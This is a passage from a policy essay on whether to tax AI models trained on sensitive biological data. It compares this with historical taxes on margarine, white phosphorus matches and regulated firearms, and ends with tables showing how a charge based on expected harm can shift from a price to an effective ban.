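The tax did not depend on an estimate of harm. The government defended the 10-cent rate by comparing the prices of margarine and butter, and defended singling out yellow margarine by pointing out that 29 states already banned it. Congress also required makers and dealers to hold licences and follow packing rules, and it let the Commissioner of Internal Revenue decide which mixtures were taxable. The government's lawyer called such decisions the "ascertainment of a scientific fact by a scientific process". A tax office would have to make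 similar decisions about biological data, where the science is much harder.

McCray also complained that Congress was destroying one industry for the benefit of another. Class rates for AI would invite companies to lobby for the same kind of advantage. A company that sells access to a closed model, for example, would gain from a high rate on competing open-weight models, whether or not those models were more dangerous.

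### White phosphorus matches

White phosphorus in matches poisoned the workers who made them and could destroy their jawbones. In *An Act To provide for a tax upon white phosphorus matches* (1912), the U.S. Congress set a tax of 2 cents per hundred matches from July 1913. Before the First World War, the best Japanese matches cost about $12.50 for 7,200 boxes at the port, or less than a fifth of a cent a box. The tax on a box of 50 white phosphorus matches would have been 1 cent, more than five times that price.

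The match tax effectively banned these matches. American manufacturers stopped making them rather than pay the tax, because a safer phosphorus compound did the same job. Congress didn't need to put a dollar value on the workers' injuries, because a tax of 1 cent or 3 cents per hundred matches would probably have had the same effect.

The rest of the Act supports this reading. It banned imports of white phosphorus matches from 1913 and exports from 1914. Congress had clear authority over foreign trade, but its power to forbid manufacture within a state was doubtful at the time, so it taxed domestic manufacture instead. Manufacturers also had to register, post a bond of at least $1,000, keep books and accept official surveillance. A manufacturer who evaded the tax could lose the factory and go to prison for up to three years.

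The white phosphorus tax worked well because Congress could define the substance by its chemistry, inspectors could test for it, and it had a close substitute. Some biological models also have a close substitute. The experiment by Maiwald and colleagues suggests that a developer working only on non-viral proteins would lose little by leaving out viral data, and so could avoid a high rate on it. A vaccine developer often has no substitute for that data, so the same rate would stop some valuable work.

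### Silencers and short-barrelled guns

In 1934 Congress put a $200 tax (about $5,000 in today's money) on making or transferring machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and shotguns, and certain other weapons. It meant to tax them out of existence. Owners also had to register them. The Federal Register (2026) describes a central registry and a class of weapons defined partly by barrel length, such as rifles with barrels under 16 inches and shotguns with barrels under 18. These lengths are easy to check but only loosely related to danger, since the law leaves out ordinary handguns.

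Congress didn't adjust the $200 tax for inflation, so by 2025 it had lost about 96% of its real value. A buyer who could afford the weapon could usually afford the tax. The permit requirement restricted purchases much more than the tax did. Buyers had to submit fingerprints, a photograph and a detailed description of the weapon, then wait for approval, which could take weeks.

A 2025 law cut the tax to zero from January 2026 for everything except machine guns and destructive devices, such as bombs. According to *No Tax! Time To Buy Suppressors, Other NFA Items*, an article on the gun trade site GAT Daily, hundreds of thousands of people have since taken advantage of the change. Even the eroded tax may have deterred some of them, although others probably postponed buying until it ended.

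Registration remained in force at first. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas ruled in *Silencer Shop Foundation v. ATF* that Congress could not require it for weapons that no longer carried the tax. The judge found that Congress had based the 1934 law only on its power to tax, and that a law based on that power has to raise at least some revenue. The government argued that registration still helped it collect a yearly tax on gun dealers and manufacturers, but the judge disagreed.

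The ruling covered only the plaintiffs and their members and customers. *Part of a key firearms law lapsed following a federal court decision* (Diaz, 2026) describes the patchwork of rules that followed and two similar cases still under way in Missouri and Kentucky. In October the government stopped enforcing registration of the untaxed weapons, except for buyers in about 15 states whose own laws require the federal process (Richer, 2026, *Justice Department won't enforce registration rules on silencers and certain guns*). The firearms agency now runs the system "on a voluntary basis" for these weapons, according to its letter quoted in *ATF Stops Enforcing National Firearms Act* (Lickenbrock, 2026), an article published by a gun-control group.

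The same tax was at first close to a ban, then became a modest fee attached to a permit, and finally disappeared along with most of the permit system. A fixed charge on biological models could lose its effect in the same way unless the law raised it with inflation.

The ruling also affects the idea of requiring small developers to file a return but pay nothing. If Congress based that duty only on its power to tax, a developer could challenge it on the same grounds. A small positive charge might be enough to save it. It would be safer for Congress to rely expressly on its power over interstate commerce as well, which it had not done in the firearms law. That power is relevant because many AI models cross state lines when somebody downloads them.

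### What a tax can still add

A high class rate may look much like a rule and still have some advantages over one.

One difference between a differentiated tax and a ban is that the tax can vary within a category. A company that trains ten models on sensitive data pays more than a company that trains one, and the rate can be lower for less sensitive data, while a ban treats every company in the category alike. But licences can also have levels, as they do in managed-access schemes, and varying the tax makes no difference if companies can't afford even the lowest rate.

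Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the AI industry could provide steady funding for oversight. A tax on all frontier training might do that, but a high rate on a small class of models would not. If only one developer pays, a single cancelled project cuts the revenue to zero, while officials still have to check for developers evading the tax. The government would have to fund that work from another source.

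The duty to file returns may be more useful than the revenue. Returns would show officials who is training which kinds of model, and the tax system already has auditors to check them. But all three historical taxes came with registration or licences, so Congress did not rely on the tax alone to find out who was making or selling the goods. A government can require registration of AI models without a high tax, and developers would probably report more honestly if the tax were low, because they would save less by hiding.

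The best reason to prefer a tax is that it lets a developer go ahead when the benefit is very large. Officials may not know which model will lead to an important drug, while its developer may have a fairly good idea. But a developer's willingness to pay is not evidence that its security is good. The firearms law dealt with this by requiring both payment and approval, and a government could do the same for the most dangerous models.

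A tax may also be easier to pass. Faivre and Cen note that the US Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, while most other laws can need more votes in the Senate. That gives legislators a reason to write a rule as a tax, but the courts may object. The Supreme Court reasserted limits on such taxes in 1922, according to Gordon's (1986) encyclopedia entry *Mccray v. United States 195 U.S. 27 (1904)*. In April 2026 a federal appeals court ruled on an 1868 ban on home distilleries. It held that Congress may tax to raise revenue but may not prohibit something under the guise of taxing it, according to Buckeye Firearms Association's *How Fifth Circuit panel's home distillery opinion could help NFA challenges*. A class rate that some developers pay would be easier to defend in court than one that nobody pays.

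### From price to prohibition

The main designs run from a pure price at the top of this table to a pure prohibition at the bottom.

| Design | What a developer must do to go ahead |
|---|---|
| Flat tax per FLOP | Pay in proportion to training compute |
| Rate by share of sensitive data | Pay more per FLOP for training on that data |
| Fixed charge for sensitive data, or for releasing weights | Pay a sum based on the expected harm |
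| Tax and permit together, as for firearms | Pay and get approval |
| Licence | Get approval |
| Ban, or a tax too high for anyone to pay | Nothing will do |

A tax combined with a cap, like the one on research compute described earlier, puts a price on use up to the cap and bans use above it.

A class rate for biological models could fall almost anywhere between a small fee and a ban, depending on the estimate of harm. In an example with invented numbers, 100 developers each want to train one model on sensitive data. The model is worth $20,000 to 60 of them, $500,000 to 30, $5 million to nine and $50 million to one. The table shows how many would pay a charge equal to the expected harm if the potential disaster would cost $1 trillion.

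| Chance that one model causes the disaster | Charge per model | Developers who pay | Revenue | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | $1,000 | 100 | $100,000 | Small fee |
| 1 in 10 million | $100,000 | 40 | $4 million | Price |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | 1 | $10 million | Almost a ban |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | 0 | $0 | Ban |

If the chance is 1 in 10 million, a tax is much better than a ban. The 40 models that go ahead under the tax are worth $110 million to their developers and cause $4 million in expected harm, so a ban would lose $106 million. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, a ban would lose only the $40 million net benefit of the most valuable model.

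If officials think these two chances are equally likely, the expected harm, and so the charge, is $5.05 million per model. That is slightly more than the model is worth to the nine developers in the $5 million group, so only one developer pays. Even if officials give the higher chance a weight of just 10%, the charge is $1.09 million and 90 of the 100 developers drop out, which is most of the way to a ban.

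A rate per FLOP would also affect models in the same class very differently. At the rate of $1,000 per 10^18 FLOP considered earlier, some of these developers would pay the tax on a model the size of RoseTTAFold, but none would pay it on one the size of Evo 2. The rate would in effect ban the larger model while only taxing the smaller one, even if the smaller one were more dangerous.

Under the low estimates of harm, a separate class is hardly worth defining, because a $1,000 charge would not change any developer's plans. A class rate is most useful under the middle estimates, where many developers would pay and many would not. Under the high estimates, a licence looks better. Only a few developers would want to go ahead at that price, so officials could examine each one and check how it protects its models as well as whether it can pay.
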